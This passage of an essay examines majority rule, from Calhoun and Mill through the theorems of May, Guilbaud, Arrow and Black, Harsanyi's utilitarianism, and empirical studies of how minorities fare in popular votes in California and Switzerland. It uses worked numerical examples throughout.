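John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and former vice-president, proposed a much stronger safeguard in *A Disquisition on Government*, published in 1851, a year after his death. He distinguished the numerical majority, which counts everyone in the community together, from the concurrent majority, which requires the consent of every major interest. Each interest decides by its own majority and can therefore veto government action.

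Calhoun complained that majorities act for private gain, and his main example was taxation. He argued that even if everyone pays the same rate, a government never spends the money evenly, so some people receive more than they pay and others less. If the first group is larger, it has a reason to keep raising taxes. Calhoun also offered a rival account of the general will. He denied that the numerical majority speaks for the people, because he thought majority rule treats a community with conflicting interests as though it had only one. In his view, the community's real opinion is what all its interests can accept.

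A small example shows the appeal of a veto. Suppose a dam would benefit three landowners by 2 each and harm two others by 5 each. Under majority rule the three build it, though it does more harm than good. If the two have a veto, they can stop it, and the three cannot fully compensate them because a total gain of 6 does not cover a loss of 10.

If the dam already exists and the two propose to remove it, the three can veto the removal. The interests and the rule are the same as before, but the outcome is the opposite, because a veto protects whatever is already in place. The two could buy the others' consent for some amount between 6 and 10, but then the people harmed by the dam would have to pay the people who benefit from it.

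Calhoun used his theory to protect slavery, which he called "a positive good" in the Senate in 1837. The free states were growing faster than the slave states, and a veto for each section would have blocked federal action against slavery, however large the national majority for it. His theory gave no voice to enslaved people, although the 1850 census counted them as more than half of South Carolina's population. Whoever lists the major interests decides whom the veto protects. Even if the list had included enslaved people and given them a veto over new laws, the slaveholders' own veto could still have blocked abolition.

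Calhoun answered critics who expected deadlock by arguing that twelve jurors regularly reach unanimous verdicts because they know they must. The comparison is weak because a juror has no stake in the verdict and loses nothing by changing his mind, whereas a slaveholder who refused to compromise kept everything he had.

### Mill's two remedies

John Stuart Mill knew Tocqueville personally and, according to Nyirkos (as reported by Tóth), probably took the concept of majority tyranny directly from him. Nyirkos also names Calhoun as an inspiration. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill asked which matters a majority may decide at all, and in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) he asked how to prevent it from deciding the matters left to it badly or selfishly.

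Mill opened *On Liberty* by attacking phrases such as "self-government". He wrote that the people who exercise power are not always the people subject to it, and that the "will of the people" in practice means the will of the most numerous or most active part of them. Following Tocqueville, he added that society can enforce its will without laws, through disapproval and exclusion. He considered this social tyranny "more formidable than many kinds of political oppression" because it reaches further into private life and is harder to escape.

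Mill's remedy is the harm principle. Society may use force or social pressure against a person's will only to prevent harm to others, and the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. Mill applied this only to adults, and excluded societies he considered backward. He used the example of a mainly Muslim country that bans pork, where most people sincerely find eating it disgusting. Mill thought the only good objection to the ban was that even a majority has no business interfering with personal tastes.

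Mill based the principle on its good consequences rather than on natural rights, so he needed to explain why majorities do badly in private matters. When the public judges how people should treat one another, he argued, it judges its own interests and is right more often than wrong. When it judges conduct that affects only the person concerned, it is "quite as likely to be wrong as right". In Condorcet's terms, the voters' accuracy falls to one half, and at that level even a huge majority is no evidence that its view is correct. This argument depends on Mill's estimate being accurate. If a majority turned out to be right about other people's private lives 60% of the time, he would have to rely on his other argument, that choosing for oneself is valuable even when one chooses badly.

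The harm principle does not stop commuters from outvoting the 40 people who live along the town's main road, because fast traffic can harm others and the town may therefore regulate it. In *Considerations*, Mill worried that such majorities would be ignorant and would legislate for their own class. The first complaint is that the majority is wrong about the common good, and the second is that it acts for private gain.

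Mill first objected that the usual way of electing a parliament does not even produce majority rule. Suppose 101 constituencies have 101 voters each, and a party wins 51 of them by 51 votes to 50. It can pass any law with the support of as few as 2,601 of the 10,201 voters, or about 25%. He favoured a scheme by the English lawyer Thomas Hare, under which a candidate needs a fixed quota of votes, here 101, and may collect them from anywhere in the country. A scattered minority with 40% of the votes would then win about 40% of the seats.

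Proportional representation gives minorities a hearing and prevents a minority from ruling as if it were a majority, but 60 representatives still outvote 40. Mill accepted this, and hoped that able minority members would influence the others in debate. To reduce the danger of ignorance, he also wanted to give educated people more than one vote, though never enough for them to pass laws favouring their own class.

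Mill's answer to class legislation again relies on cancelling opposed interests. He thought that workers and employers should control about equal numbers of votes in parliament. Most members of each class would follow its interest, but a few on each side would put justice and the general good first, and those few could decide the result by joining the other side. Suppose each class has 50 seats in a parliament of 100, and a tenth of each class's members vote on the merits. The 45 votes for each class's interest cancel, and the other ten decide. If the workers had 60 seats and the employers 40, the 54 votes for the workers' interest would win however the ten voted.

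Mill's proposal to balance workers and employers in parliament is a more practical version of Rousseau's sentence, because it explains how private interests could cancel and leave only votes about the common good. But workers greatly outnumbered employers, so balancing them would require giving each employer's vote more weight. Someone would also have to decide which two interests to balance, and a dispute between landowners and manufacturers, or between two religions, would divide the same parliament along different lines.

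## Black, Arrow, May and Guilbaud, 1948–1979: what can be proved about majority rule

Condorcet's *Essai* infuriated Mill, according to Guilbaud, and few people studied it in the century after its publication. Its problems drew attention again between 1948 and 1952, when the Scottish economist Duncan Black, the American mathematician Kenneth May, Kenneth Arrow and Guilbaud each proved theorems about voting. They took the ballots as given, without asking whether voters are well informed or selfish, and worked out which aggregation rules could meet certain conditions, such as treating all voters alike.

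### May: the sign of a sum

May (1952) proved in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* that majority rule is the only rule for two options that meets four conditions. Each vote is coded as +1, −1 or 0, and a rule turns the list of votes into one of these numbers, with 0 meaning a tie. Majority rule takes the sign of the sum of the votes. Hansen's (2009) lecture slides, which have the same title as May's paper, give for each condition a rule that breaks it but meets the other three.

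| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | Every combination of votes has exactly one result, which may be a tie | Majority rule, except that a tie adopts both options |
| Anonymity | Swapping ballots among voters never changes the result | Majority rule, except that one member's vote counts twice |
| Neutrality | If every voter switches sides, the result switches too | One option needs more than two-thirds of the votes |
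| Positive responsiveness | If an option is winning or tied and one voter moves towards it, it wins outright | An option wins only if everyone votes for it, and all other votes are ties |

The proof starts with anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side matters. Suppose 50 people support a law, 50 oppose it, and it passes. If all 100 switch sides, neutrality requires the law to fail. But the count is still 50 to 50, so by anonymity it must pass. The only consistent result is a tie. If one opponent abstains, positive responsiveness requires the law to pass by 50 votes to 49. Repeating this step shows that the law also passes with any larger lead, and by neutrality it fails whenever its opponents lead.

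May's theorem gives a better defence of subtracting votes than Hobbes or Locke did, because it starts from the equal treatment of voters and options rather than from force. Still, one can reasonably reject some of its conditions. Rousseau wanted larger majorities for more serious questions. This violates neutrality, because the existing law can then survive with fewer votes than its opponents need to change it. Positive responsiveness lets 501 votes defeat 500, although on Condorcet's assumptions such a majority is no more reliable than a single voter. Votes are also limited to +1, 0 or −1, so they cannot show how strongly a voter prefers one option.

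The theorem also applies only after someone has chosen the two options. The town's vote on raising its speed limit meets all four conditions, but this does not show that "raise it" and "keep it" were the right alternatives to offer people who were divided between 40 and 50 km/h. The conditions also do not show that the sum is anybody's will. They restrict how ballots determine a result, and majority rule would meet them even if half of the voters tossed a coin.

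May thought that his result also covered choices among more than two options, because a group's preference between each pair would determine all its choices. Hansen reports Arrow's objection that this follows only if the pairwise results are consistent, since a majority cycle does not determine what the group should choose from all the options. Arrow added that many methods meet May's conditions for these larger choices, including plurality rule and adding up the ranks voters give each option.

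### Guilbaud's table of signs

According to Monjardet's *Liminary on Guilbaud's 1952 paper*, Guilbaud published his paper in late 1952, in the same journal issue as a lecture Arrow had given in Paris that June. Arrow had credited the discovery of majority cycles to Edward Nanson, a mathematician in Melbourne. Guilbaud pointed out that Nanson had drawn on Condorcet. He also linked the economists' attempts to construct a collective preference with what Hobbes and Rousseau had written about a general will.

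Guilbaud wrote out Condorcet's example as three additions to show how a cycle arises. Question *x* is whether B is better than C, *y* whether C is better than A, and *z* whether A is better than B. Each yes counts as +1 and each no as −1.

| Voters | Ranking | *x* | *y* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | A, B, C | +23 | −23 | +23 |
| 17 | B, C, A | +17 | +17 | −17 |
| 2 | B, A, C | +2 | −2 | −2 |
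| 10 | C, A, B | −10 | +10 | +10 |
| 8 | C, B, A | −8 | +8 | −8 |
| Net vote | | +24 | +10 | +6 |
| Sign | | + | + | + |

Within each column, opposed votes cancel just as they did in the town's first ballot, because yes and no are contradictory answers to a single question. But a row of three signs can be filled in eight ways, and only six of them are rankings. The other two, + + + and − − −, are cycles. No voter can hold a cycle as an opinion, yet the majority's answers form one.

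Adding up each column separately discards the connection between a voter's answers. The 23 voters in the top row answer no to *y* because they answer yes to *x* and *z*, but the addition combines their −23 under *y* only with other people's votes on *y*, which outweigh it.

### How often cycles occur

Arrow had cited the deliberations of the US Congress on school funding as a real case of a cycle, but Guilbaud thought that isolated examples could not show how often cycles occur. He counted possible cases instead. If three voters can each hold any of the six rankings of three options, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations, and 12 of them produce a cycle, or 5.6%. The proportion rises to 7.0% with 5 voters, 7.8% with 9 and 8.4% with 25. As the number of voters grows without limit, it approaches

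1 − (3/π) arccos(1/√3) ≈ 0.0877, or 8.77%.

Guilbaud gave no derivation, but the formula follows from his table of signs. Any two columns have the same sign for two of the six rankings and opposite signs for the other four, so the correlation between them is (2 − 4)/6 = −1/3. In a very large electorate, the three net votes follow a normal distribution with these correlations, and the probability that all three have the same sign is 8.77%.

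The calculation assumes that every ranking is equally likely and that voters form their opinions independently. Neither holds in a real electorate, and with many voters even a small departure can greatly change the probability of a cycle. If each of millions of voters is slightly more likely than not to prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, a cycle is almost impossible. If the last preference leans slightly towards C over A instead, a cycle is almost certain. The 8.77% is therefore more useful as a benchmark than as a forecast. Guilbaud suggested looking for a specific cause in how opinions conflict if cycles occurred much more often than one time in ten.

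The number of options affects the frequency of cycles more than the number of voters does. In *Social choice theory and the "Centre de Mathématique Sociale"*, Monjardet (2005) gives a frequency, under the same assumptions, of 49% for 3 voters and 6 options, and about 96% for 25 voters and 9 options, a size he considers realistic for an academic committee. These figures include cycles among the lower-ranked options, so they overstate how often a committee would fail to identify a winner.

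### Looking for a better rule

Combining things one component at a time can also go wrong outside voting. In the 1830s, the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet proposed describing an "average man" by averaging people's height, weight, strength and other characteristics. The economist Antoine Augustin Cournot objected in 1843 that the separate averages might not fit together, making such a man impossible. He used triangles as an illustration, and Guilbaud worked out an example with four right triangles, whose sides are 5, 12 and 13; 15, 8 and 17; 3, 4 and 5; and 7, 24 and 25. The average sides are 7.5, 12 and 15. But 7.5² + 12² is 200.25 and 15² is 225, so the average triangle has no right angle.

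If we instead average the squares of the right triangles' sides and then take square roots, the result is always a right triangle. Guilbaud looked for a voting rule that would likewise always combine consistent opinions into a consistent one.

He described rules by their winning coalitions, the groups that get their way when everyone else votes against them. In a club of five under majority rule, any three members are a winning coalition. Guilbaud assumed that the same coalitions win on every question, and first asked what is necessary to avoid contradictions between two questions. He found two conditions:

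- If a coalition wins, everyone outside it would lose, and if it loses, everyone outside it would win.
- A winning coalition still wins if more members join it.

The second condition requires a group to win whenever a smaller group within it would win. If nobody can accept proposition P without also accepting Q, everyone who supports P also supports Q. An assembly that adopts P must therefore not reject Q, so Q's supporters must win whenever P's supporters do.

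Many rules besides majority rule meet these conditions. In one of Guilbaud's examples, a committee has seven members, A to G. Five members normally outvote two, but seven trios can outvote the other four: ABC, ADE, AFG, BDF, BEG, CDG and CEF. Every member belongs to three of these trios, so nobody has a privileged position, and giving members different numbers of votes could not reproduce the rule. Guilbaud called all such rules majority rules in a broad sense.

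With three connected questions, only one kind of rule is left. Suppose that two winning coalitions overlap in a group that cannot win by itself. By the first condition, everyone outside the overlap forms a third winning coalition. Let members of the first coalition vote yes on *x*, members of the second on *y* and members of the third on *z*, with everyone voting no otherwise. All three proposals pass. Everyone belongs to at least one coalition and nobody belongs to all three, so each voter has voted yes once or twice, which corresponds to a possible ranking. The collective result, + + +, doesn't correspond to any ranking. To rule this out, the overlap of two winning coalitions must always be a winning coalition.

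Suppose the smallest winning coalition has more than one member. No member can win alone, so for any one member, all the other voters together must be a winning coalition. The overlap between that coalition and the original one is the original minus that member, and it must win too. But then the original coalition was not the smallest. The smallest winning coalition therefore has exactly one member, who decides every question.

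Guilbaud's theorem is thus that a rule has to follow the opinion of a single voter if it applies in the same way to every question and never turns consistent individual opinions into an inconsistent collective one. He found this disappointing, since a rule that ignores everybody else hardly aggregates opinions at all. The result covers not only preferences but also other connected yes/no questions, such as those in Daunou's syllogism. Mongin (2012), in *Une source méconnue de la théorie de l'agrégation des jugements*, regards this generality as Guilbaud's main discovery and notes that economists took fifty years to recognise its value.

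### Arrow's theorem

Arrow had already arrived at a dictator by a different route in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). He considered rules that turn voters' rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. In the version that became standard after the second edition of 1963, he required the following:

- **Unrestricted domain:** whatever rankings the voters have, the rule produces a complete and consistent collective ranking.
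- **Unanimity:** if every voter prefers A to B, the collective ranking places A above B.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective order of A and B depends only on how each voter ranks A against B.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no voter whose every preference becomes the collective preference regardless of what the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting on each pair of options violates the first condition because it can produce a cycle. The Borda count violates independence, the fault Daunou complained about when he found that C's presence could change the order of A and B.

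Arrow's theorem differs from Guilbaud's mainly in not assuming that the same coalitions win on every question. A rule may let one group decide between A and B and another group decide between B and C. Arrow's proof first shows that a group that can decide between one pair of options can decide between every pair.

Suppose a group G can place A above B when everyone else prefers B. Now add a third option, C. Suppose the members of G rank A first, B second and C third, while everyone else ranks B above both A and C. The collective ranking must place A above B because of G's power, B above C because everyone agrees on that, and therefore A above C. The voters outside G may rank A and C in either order, and by independence the collective order of A and C depends only on how voters rank those two. So G can place A above C however everyone else ranks them. Repeating the argument with other options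 gives G the same power over every pair.

Once it is shown that a coalition able to decide one pair of options can decide every pair, Guilbaud's argument about overlapping coalitions leads to a single voter with that power, with a little extra work to handle collective ties. Mongin says the best-known proof of this kind circulated from the 1970s onwards, and thinks Guilbaud just missed inventing the method. Monjardet credits Guilbaud with using it implicitly. Monjardet's view seems fairer, since Guilbaud's text contains the argument that the common part of two winning coalitions must itself win.

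*A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* (2020) proves a quantitative version of Arrow's theorem in a model with correlated voters. If a rule meets Arrow's other conditions and differs by more than a given amount from the few rules that never produce a contradiction, such as dictatorships, it produces a contradiction with at least some fixed probability, however many voters there are. This probability may be very small, so a committee might reasonably accept the risk.

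Independence is probably the condition people most often want to give up. It keeps candidates with no chance of winning from changing the result, but it also prevents a rule from using rankings as evidence of intensity. If one voter places A just above B and another places B above A with ten options in between, Arrow's condition treats the two preferences as equal and opposite. Someone who thinks those ten options are some evidence of strength of feeling has a reason to accept Borda's count despite its defects.

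Guilbaud concluded from the mathematics that only two extremes are coherent, consensus and servitude. This is close to Rousseau's view, and Guilbaud quoted the passage in which Rousseau describes unanimity among free citizens and among a people that has lost its liberty. Guilbaud's conclusion is too strong, because his paper also contains a case in which people disagree widely, nobody dictates, and majorities never contradict each other.

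### Black: options on one scale

Duncan Black published this case in 1948. In Guilbaud's version, an assembly chooses whether to spend 1,000, 1,500, 2,000 or 3,000. Someone whose favourite is 1,500 might have either 1,000 or 2,000 as a second choice, but would hardly prefer 3,000 to 2,000. Such preferences are single-peaked, which means that each voter has a favourite position on the scale and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Only 8 of the 24 possible rankings of four options are single-peaked, and only 16 of the 120 rankings of five.

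Black showed that if all voters have single-peaked preferences over the same scale, the median voter's favourite position cannot lose a majority vote to any other. The median voter is the one in the middle when voters are ordered by their favourite positions. This position beats every lower option because the median voter and everyone with a higher favourite prefer it, and they are a majority. It beats every higher option because the median voter and everyone with a lower favourite are also a majority.

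The town's three speed limits lie on one scale, and 40 voters favour 30 km/h, 35 favour 40 km/h and 25 favour 50 km/h. When the voters are ordered by the limit they favour, the 50th and 51st both want 40 km/h, so it is the median and beats both other limits as long as preferences are single-peaked. The second choices of the 35 voters who favour 40 km/h affect only whether 30 or 50 km/h comes second.

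Single-peaked preferences also make it possible to cancel contrary opinions. We repeatedly remove one voter who wants the lowest remaining limit together with one who wants the highest. The 25 votes for 50 km/h cancel 25 of the votes for 30. The last 15 votes for 30 then cancel 15 of the votes for 40, and all 20 remaining voters want 40 km/h. Although a vote for 30 and a vote for 50 may both be wrong about the best limit, they cancel because they lie on opposite sides of the median, so removing both leaves the median unchanged.

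The mean of the 100 preferred limits, by contrast, is 38.5 km/h. If the 25 fastest drivers claimed to want 90 km/h instead of 50, the mean would rise to 48.5, but the median would stay at 40. Voters therefore have no reason to exaggerate when the median decides. But the median ignores the intensity of preferences, even when those who want 30 km/h have much more at stake than everyone else. It can also be the wrong limit for the town, since being in the middle doesn't make a limit the best one.

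Preferences over a numerical scale are not always single-peaked. Some parents might want either excellent public schools, paid for by high taxes, or very low taxes that leave them enough money for private schools. For them, moderate spending is the worst option. If enough voters think this way, even a choice among three budgets can produce a cycle.

Guilbaud emphasised that the danger of contradictions does not simply grow with disagreement. If several questions are logically independent, voters may combine their answers in every possible way and the majority's answers will still be consistent. Voters may also be spread across the whole length of a single scale without causing a contradiction. Contradictions can arise when voters rule out some combinations of answers as inconsistent but the remaining opinions lack a suitable structure, such as a common order. This gives a more precise meaning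 to the idea that a people must have something in common before majority votes can express a single opinion. It can be enough that they see the options in the same order, even if they all want different things.

### Dividing a sum of money

Many decisions involve more than one scale. A budget covers schools, roads and police, and a person can want more spending on one and less on another. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo have $90 to divide by majority vote, and each wants as much as possible. Once Ann's and Ben's shares are fixed, Cleo gets the rest, so they have two independent amounts to decide.

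| Proposal | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Who prefers it to the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 30 | 30 | 30 | |
| First change | 45 | 45 | 0 | Ann and Ben |
| Second change | 65 | 0 | 25 | Ann and Cleo |
| Equal shares again | 30 | 30 | 30 | Ben and Cleo |

Each proposal beats the one before it by two votes to one, and the last proposal is the division they started with. No other division would end the cycle, because at least one person always receives some money, and the other two can vote to take it and share it.

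The economist Charles Plott showed in 1967 that stable results are unusual when there are two or more dimensions. In his main case, there is an odd number of voters and the proposal is exactly what one of them wants. It can survive every small amendment only under a very strict form of cancelling, in which the other voters form pairs whose members want to move it in exactly opposite directions. On a single line, the wishes of voters on either side of the median balance easily because there are only two directions. A plane has infinitely many, and the balance is usually lost if one voter changes their mind slightly.

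In 1976, the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that without such a balance, a series of majority votes can lead from any proposal to any other if voters prefer proposals closer to their favourite point. He extended the result to more general preferences in 1979, and Norman Schofield published related work on instability in 1978. The person who decides what to vote on next can therefore have great power. If Ann has this role, she can start with equal shares and propose $45, $45 and $0 for herself, Ben and Cleo, then $85, $0 and $5, and finally $88, $1 and $1. All three proposals pass, because she and Ben vote for the first and third, and she and Cleo vote for the second.

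This result depends on Ben and Cleo looking only one vote ahead. If Ben foresaw that accepting $45 would leave him with $1, he would probably reject Ann's first proposal. Cleo could also demand a vote on her own proposal. McKelvey's theorem shows that majority preferences do not prevent such a sequence, but it does not imply that real assemblies will go through one. William Riker later made this kind of instability central to his argument against the idea of a popular will.

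### Harsanyi: adding utilities instead of votes

Unlike amounts of money, numbers that only represent rankings cannot meaningfully be added across people, so we cannot avoid cycles by adding up each option's numbers. Guilbaud gives an example with three voters, where a higher number means a better option.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Voter 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
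| Sum | 5 | 4 | 6 |

Here C comes first and B last. Voter 1 could have written 0, 3 and 4 without changing the order of the options. The sums would then be 5, 6 and 7, and B would rank above A. Guilbaud found that choosing different numbers for the same individual rankings can produce any collective ranking that does not contradict a unanimous preference.

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi used choices between lotteries to give the numbers more meaning. Suppose Voter 1 is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with a one-third chance of C and a two-thirds chance of A. Then B lies a third of the way from A to C on this voter's scale. The numbers 0, 1 and 3 for A, B and C represent this correctly, while 0, 3 and 4 do not.

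Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and that the preferences attributed to society satisfy them too. He added one condition that connects the two: if every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, society must also be indifferent. He proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, apart from a constant:

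*W* = *a*₁*U*₁ + *a*₂*U*₂ + … + *aₙUₙ*.

Such a sum cannot produce a cycle, and it reflects how strongly people prefer one option to another. For the five farmers, it favors the drain that the majority rejects, provided that all five stakes are measured in the same unit and weighted equally. It can also settle how to divide the $90. If each person's utility is the square root of the money they receive, equal shares give a total utility of 16.4, compared with 13.4 for a split of $45, $45 and $0, and 11.4 for $88, $1 and $1.

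But the theorem does not determine the weights. Suppose we triple Voter 2's numbers to 3, 6 and 0. This voter would make the same choice between any two lotteries, so those choices cannot show which scale is right. The sums change to 7, 8 and 6, and C falls from first place to last. To choose between the two results, someone must compare the strength of Voter 2's preferences with that of the others.

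Harsanyi believed we can make such comparisons by imagining ourselves in another person's position with that person's tastes. Arrow rejected them as meaningless. Guilbaud recalls that Vilfredo Pareto, Francis Edgeworth and others answered such objections by saying that people in society make these comparisons every day. They do, since every tax and speed limit favours some people's interests over others', but this does not show that the comparisons are correct. Anyone who adds utilities still has to explain why one person's gain of 2 should outweigh another's loss of 1.

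Harsanyi's numbers come from choices between lotteries, so they may partly measure attitudes to risk instead of the strength of preferences. A cautious person and a bold one may care equally about an outcome but accept different risks to get it. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying the expected-utility axioms to society. Suppose that Ann and Ben both need a medicine, that there is only one dose, and that giving it to either would be equally good. Harsanyi's axioms imply that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to Ann. Many people would think the coin toss fairer because it gives Ben a chance, but the weighted sum cannot reflect that fairness unless the chance itself affects Ann's or Ben's utility.

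## From 1956: measuring the harm to minorities

Harsanyi's sum gives a strong preference more weight than a weak one, which equal votes cannot do. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the American political scientist Robert Dahl asked what this limit means for majority rule when most people hardly care about an issue and the rest care a great deal. Madison, Tocqueville and Mill had described the tyranny of the majority without offering a way to measure it. Dahl's case is easy to put into numbers, and later researchers counted how often minorities lose when majorities vote on minorities' rights.

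### Intensity

Suppose 100 people vote on a measure that would benefit 51 of them by 1 unit each and harm the other 49 by 10 units each. The measure passes with a net vote of +2. The gains total 51 and the losses 490, a net loss of 439. The gains would outweigh the losses only if each member of the majority gained more than about 9.6 units.

If the units are dollars, we can avoid Arrow's objection to comparing one person's gain with another's loss. Suppose the 49 each paid $2 to stop the measure. The 51 would receive about $1.92 each, and all 100 people would be better off than if it had passed. Such payments are hard to arrange in a large electorate, and they give the majority a reason to propose more harmful measures so that it can collect money for dropping them.

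Dahl wrote of cases like this that "probably no one would advocate the Rule for every situation". Kendall and Carey (1968) quote him in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, along with the political theorist Henry Mayo. Mayo granted that letting a lukewarm majority overrule passionate dissenters would offend common sense, but he called the example artificial. He thought such a case would arise, if at all, only with "alienated or permanent" minorities.

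Kendall and Carey give the example of two couples at a dinner party deciding how to spend the evening. Three of the four have only mild preferences, but Mr. Smith is exhausted and badly wants to sit and chat. Kendall and Carey reject the view that a preference should win just because it is intense, though some theorists would find it obvious that Mr. Smith should get his way. They also doubt that polls asking people how strongly they agree can measure intensity in a politically useful way.

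Their caution seems right, because strength of feeling is a poor guide to harm. Calhoun's slaveholders felt strongly about keeping slavery. A man who hates his neighbours' religion may feel as strongly about closing their church as they do about keeping it open. Anyone who wants to weigh votes by how strongly people feel must first decide whether to count his hatred.

Dahl concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule could solve the problem. For example, giving every American state two senators protects people in small states, whether or not they care more than others about the issue. He thought American democracy lasted because most citizens, and the politicians they elected, agreed on important values.

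### Persistence

A minority can also do badly without caring more than anyone else. Suppose a town of 100 people votes on ten issues and splits 60 to 40 on each. If the same 60 people win every time, the other 40 never win. If the split is instead random on each issue, each person can expect to win about six times, and the chance of a particular person losing all ten votes is 0.4^10, or about one in 10,000. The vote totals would be the same in both cases, with a net vote of +20 on every issue.

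Adding up gains and losses doesn't reveal the difference either. If each win is worth +1 to a voter and each defeat −1, the ten issues produce a total of 200 in both cases. With random divisions, each person gains 2 on average. With a fixed division, 60 people gain 10 each and 40 lose 10 each. Persistence therefore changes who gets the total but not its size, which depends on intensity. A rule that corrects for intensity may do nothing about persistence, and vice versa.

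### Choosing a rule before the issues arise

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock took the position of someone who must accept a voting rule before knowing what the group will vote on. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), they identified two drawbacks of group decisions. The group may choose against a person's interest, and reaching agreement takes time and effort.

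The harm people suffer from laws they oppose falls as more votes are required to pass a law, and it disappears under unanimity, because every law then needs everyone's consent. The effort of reaching agreement rises, because each additional person whose vote is needed can hold out for better terms. The best rule is the one that minimizes the total of the two. The following invented figures show how the choice depends on what is at stake.

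| Votes required out of 100 | Cost of being overruled | Cost of reaching agreement | Total | Total if being overruled costs a fifth as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 70 | 2 | 72 | 16 |
| 51 | 30 | 8 | 38 | 14 |
| 67 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 18 |
| 90 | 5 | 45 | 50 | 46 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A two-thirds majority is best for the serious issue and a simple majority for the minor one, much as Rousseau advised. On this approach, 51 votes are special only because a lower requirement would let 25 people pass a law and another 25 repeal it.

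The political scientist Douglas Rae objected that the argument for unanimity depends on treating unwanted laws as far more harmful than the lack of needed ones. Calhoun's veto had the same weakness, because the landowners who gained from an existing dam could stop the others from removing it.

Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, asked how many members of a community should have to agree before it imposes a policy. He treated the two ways of losing, voting for a proposal that fails and voting against one that passes, as equally bad. On that assumption, simple majority rule gives a person the lowest chance of losing. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that it is the only rule that does so.

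As Guilbaud had noted, following the larger side on a choice between two options disappoints the fewest people. If everyone is equally likely to end up in any position, each person's chance of disappointment equals the average share of people disappointed, so majority rule minimises that chance too. In a committee of five where each member independently has a 50% chance of supporting a proposal, a member loses 31% of the time under majority rule, 37.5% if a proposal needs four votes, and 47% if it needs all five.

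A persistent minority violates the assumption that everyone is equally likely to end up on either side. In the town with the fixed division, the average chance of losing is still 40%, and no other rule would make it lower. But this average combines 60 people who never lose with 40 who always do. If the town let the minority decide four of the ten issues, the 60 would lose four times and the 40 six times, and the average chance of losing would rise to 48%.

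Someone who did not know which group they would belong to might well accept those eight extra points to avoid losing every time. The theorem cannot settle that choice, because it concerns only how often people lose. It also treats all issues alike, so it does not account for how strongly people feel about them. In the example with 51 winners and 49 losers, majority rule does the most harm even though it disappoints the fewest people.

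### Counting defeats at the ballot box

Many American states let citizens put proposed laws directly to a popular vote. Gamble (1997), in *Putting Civil-Rights to a Popular Vote*, studied more than three decades of such votes in five areas: housing and public accommodations for racial minorities, school desegregation, gay rights, English-language laws, and AIDS policies. Voters approved over three-quarters of the citizen initiatives that restricted civil rights, but only a third of all initiatives and popular referendums. *Do Popular Votes on Rights Create Animosity Toward Minorities?* mentions examples such as measures that repealed school desegregation in several states and one that repealed fair access to housing in California.

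This is a large difference, but campaigners choose which measures to put on the ballot. If they propose restrictions mainly where they expect to win, the high success rate partly reflects their choices. The rate also doesn't show how minorities do in popular votes generally, since most measures don't deal with civil rights.

Hajnal, Gerber and Louch (2002), in *Minorities and Direct Legislation*, therefore looked at a wider range of issues. They used 17 *Los Angeles Times* exit polls from 1978 to 2000, which asked Californians how they had voted on 51 propositions. For each racial or ethnic group, they estimated a voter's chance of being on the winning side, holding income, education, party and other characteristics constant.

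| Voters | All 51 propositions | Issues minorities called most important | Measures aimed at minorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62% | 59% | 71% |
| Black | 60% | 59% | 64% |
| Asian American | 60% | 59% | 56% |
| Latino | 59% | 52% | 40% |

The differences are small except in the last column and among Latinos. White voters made up 68% of the electorate and could have won every vote by voting together, but on the average proposition only 61% of them voted the same way. The winning side therefore kept changing, unlike in the town, where the division was fixed. Hajnal and colleagues conclude that critics have overstated the harm. They found that only eight of 128 initiatives and referendums since 1970 directly targeted racial or ethnic groups. The last column covers the six of these for which they had data.

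A success rate above one half is less impressive than it sounds, because most voters are on the winning side by definition, and even people who voted by coin toss would win half the time. Latinos won somewhat more often than that overall, but did worse on the measures aimed at minorities. These included Proposition 187, which denied most public services to illegal immigrants, and Proposition 209, which ended affirmative action in public education, hiring and contracting. A tally of wins gives such a measure the same weight as a routine bond issue, which raises the problem of intensity again. The polls also left out people who could not vote, including the immigrants whom Proposition 187 targeted.

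Neither count shows whether minorities would have done better without popular votes. Hainmueller and Hangartner, in *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (2019), point out that such studies have no control group, so they cannot rule out that legislatures might have passed the same measures. They quote a review by John Matsusaka, who noted that legislatures passed almost all the segregation laws in the American South and that elected representatives interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War. He found no convincing evidence that popular votes undermine minority rights more often than legislatures do.

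### Swiss passports

Switzerland provided the missing comparison. Its municipalities decide whether to grant citizenship to foreign residents, and in the early 1990s about 79% of them decided by popular vote. Most voted by a show of hands at a citizens' assembly, while a few used secret ballots. In 2003 the Federal Court banned secret ballots on citizenship because rejected applicants have a right to appeal and therefore need reasons, which a secret ballot cannot provide. Further rulings and new cantonal laws led about 600 of the municipalities studied to transfer these decisions from voters to elected councils.

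Hainmueller and Hangartner followed about 1,400 municipalities from 1991 to 2009 and compared each with itself before and after the change from popular votes to councils, allowing for national trends. Under popular votes, an average of 2% of eligible foreigners became citizens each year. The change raised the rate by 1.22 percentage points, or about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 79%. They roughly estimate that about 12,000 fewer immigrants would have become citizens over five years if those municipalities had kept popular votes.

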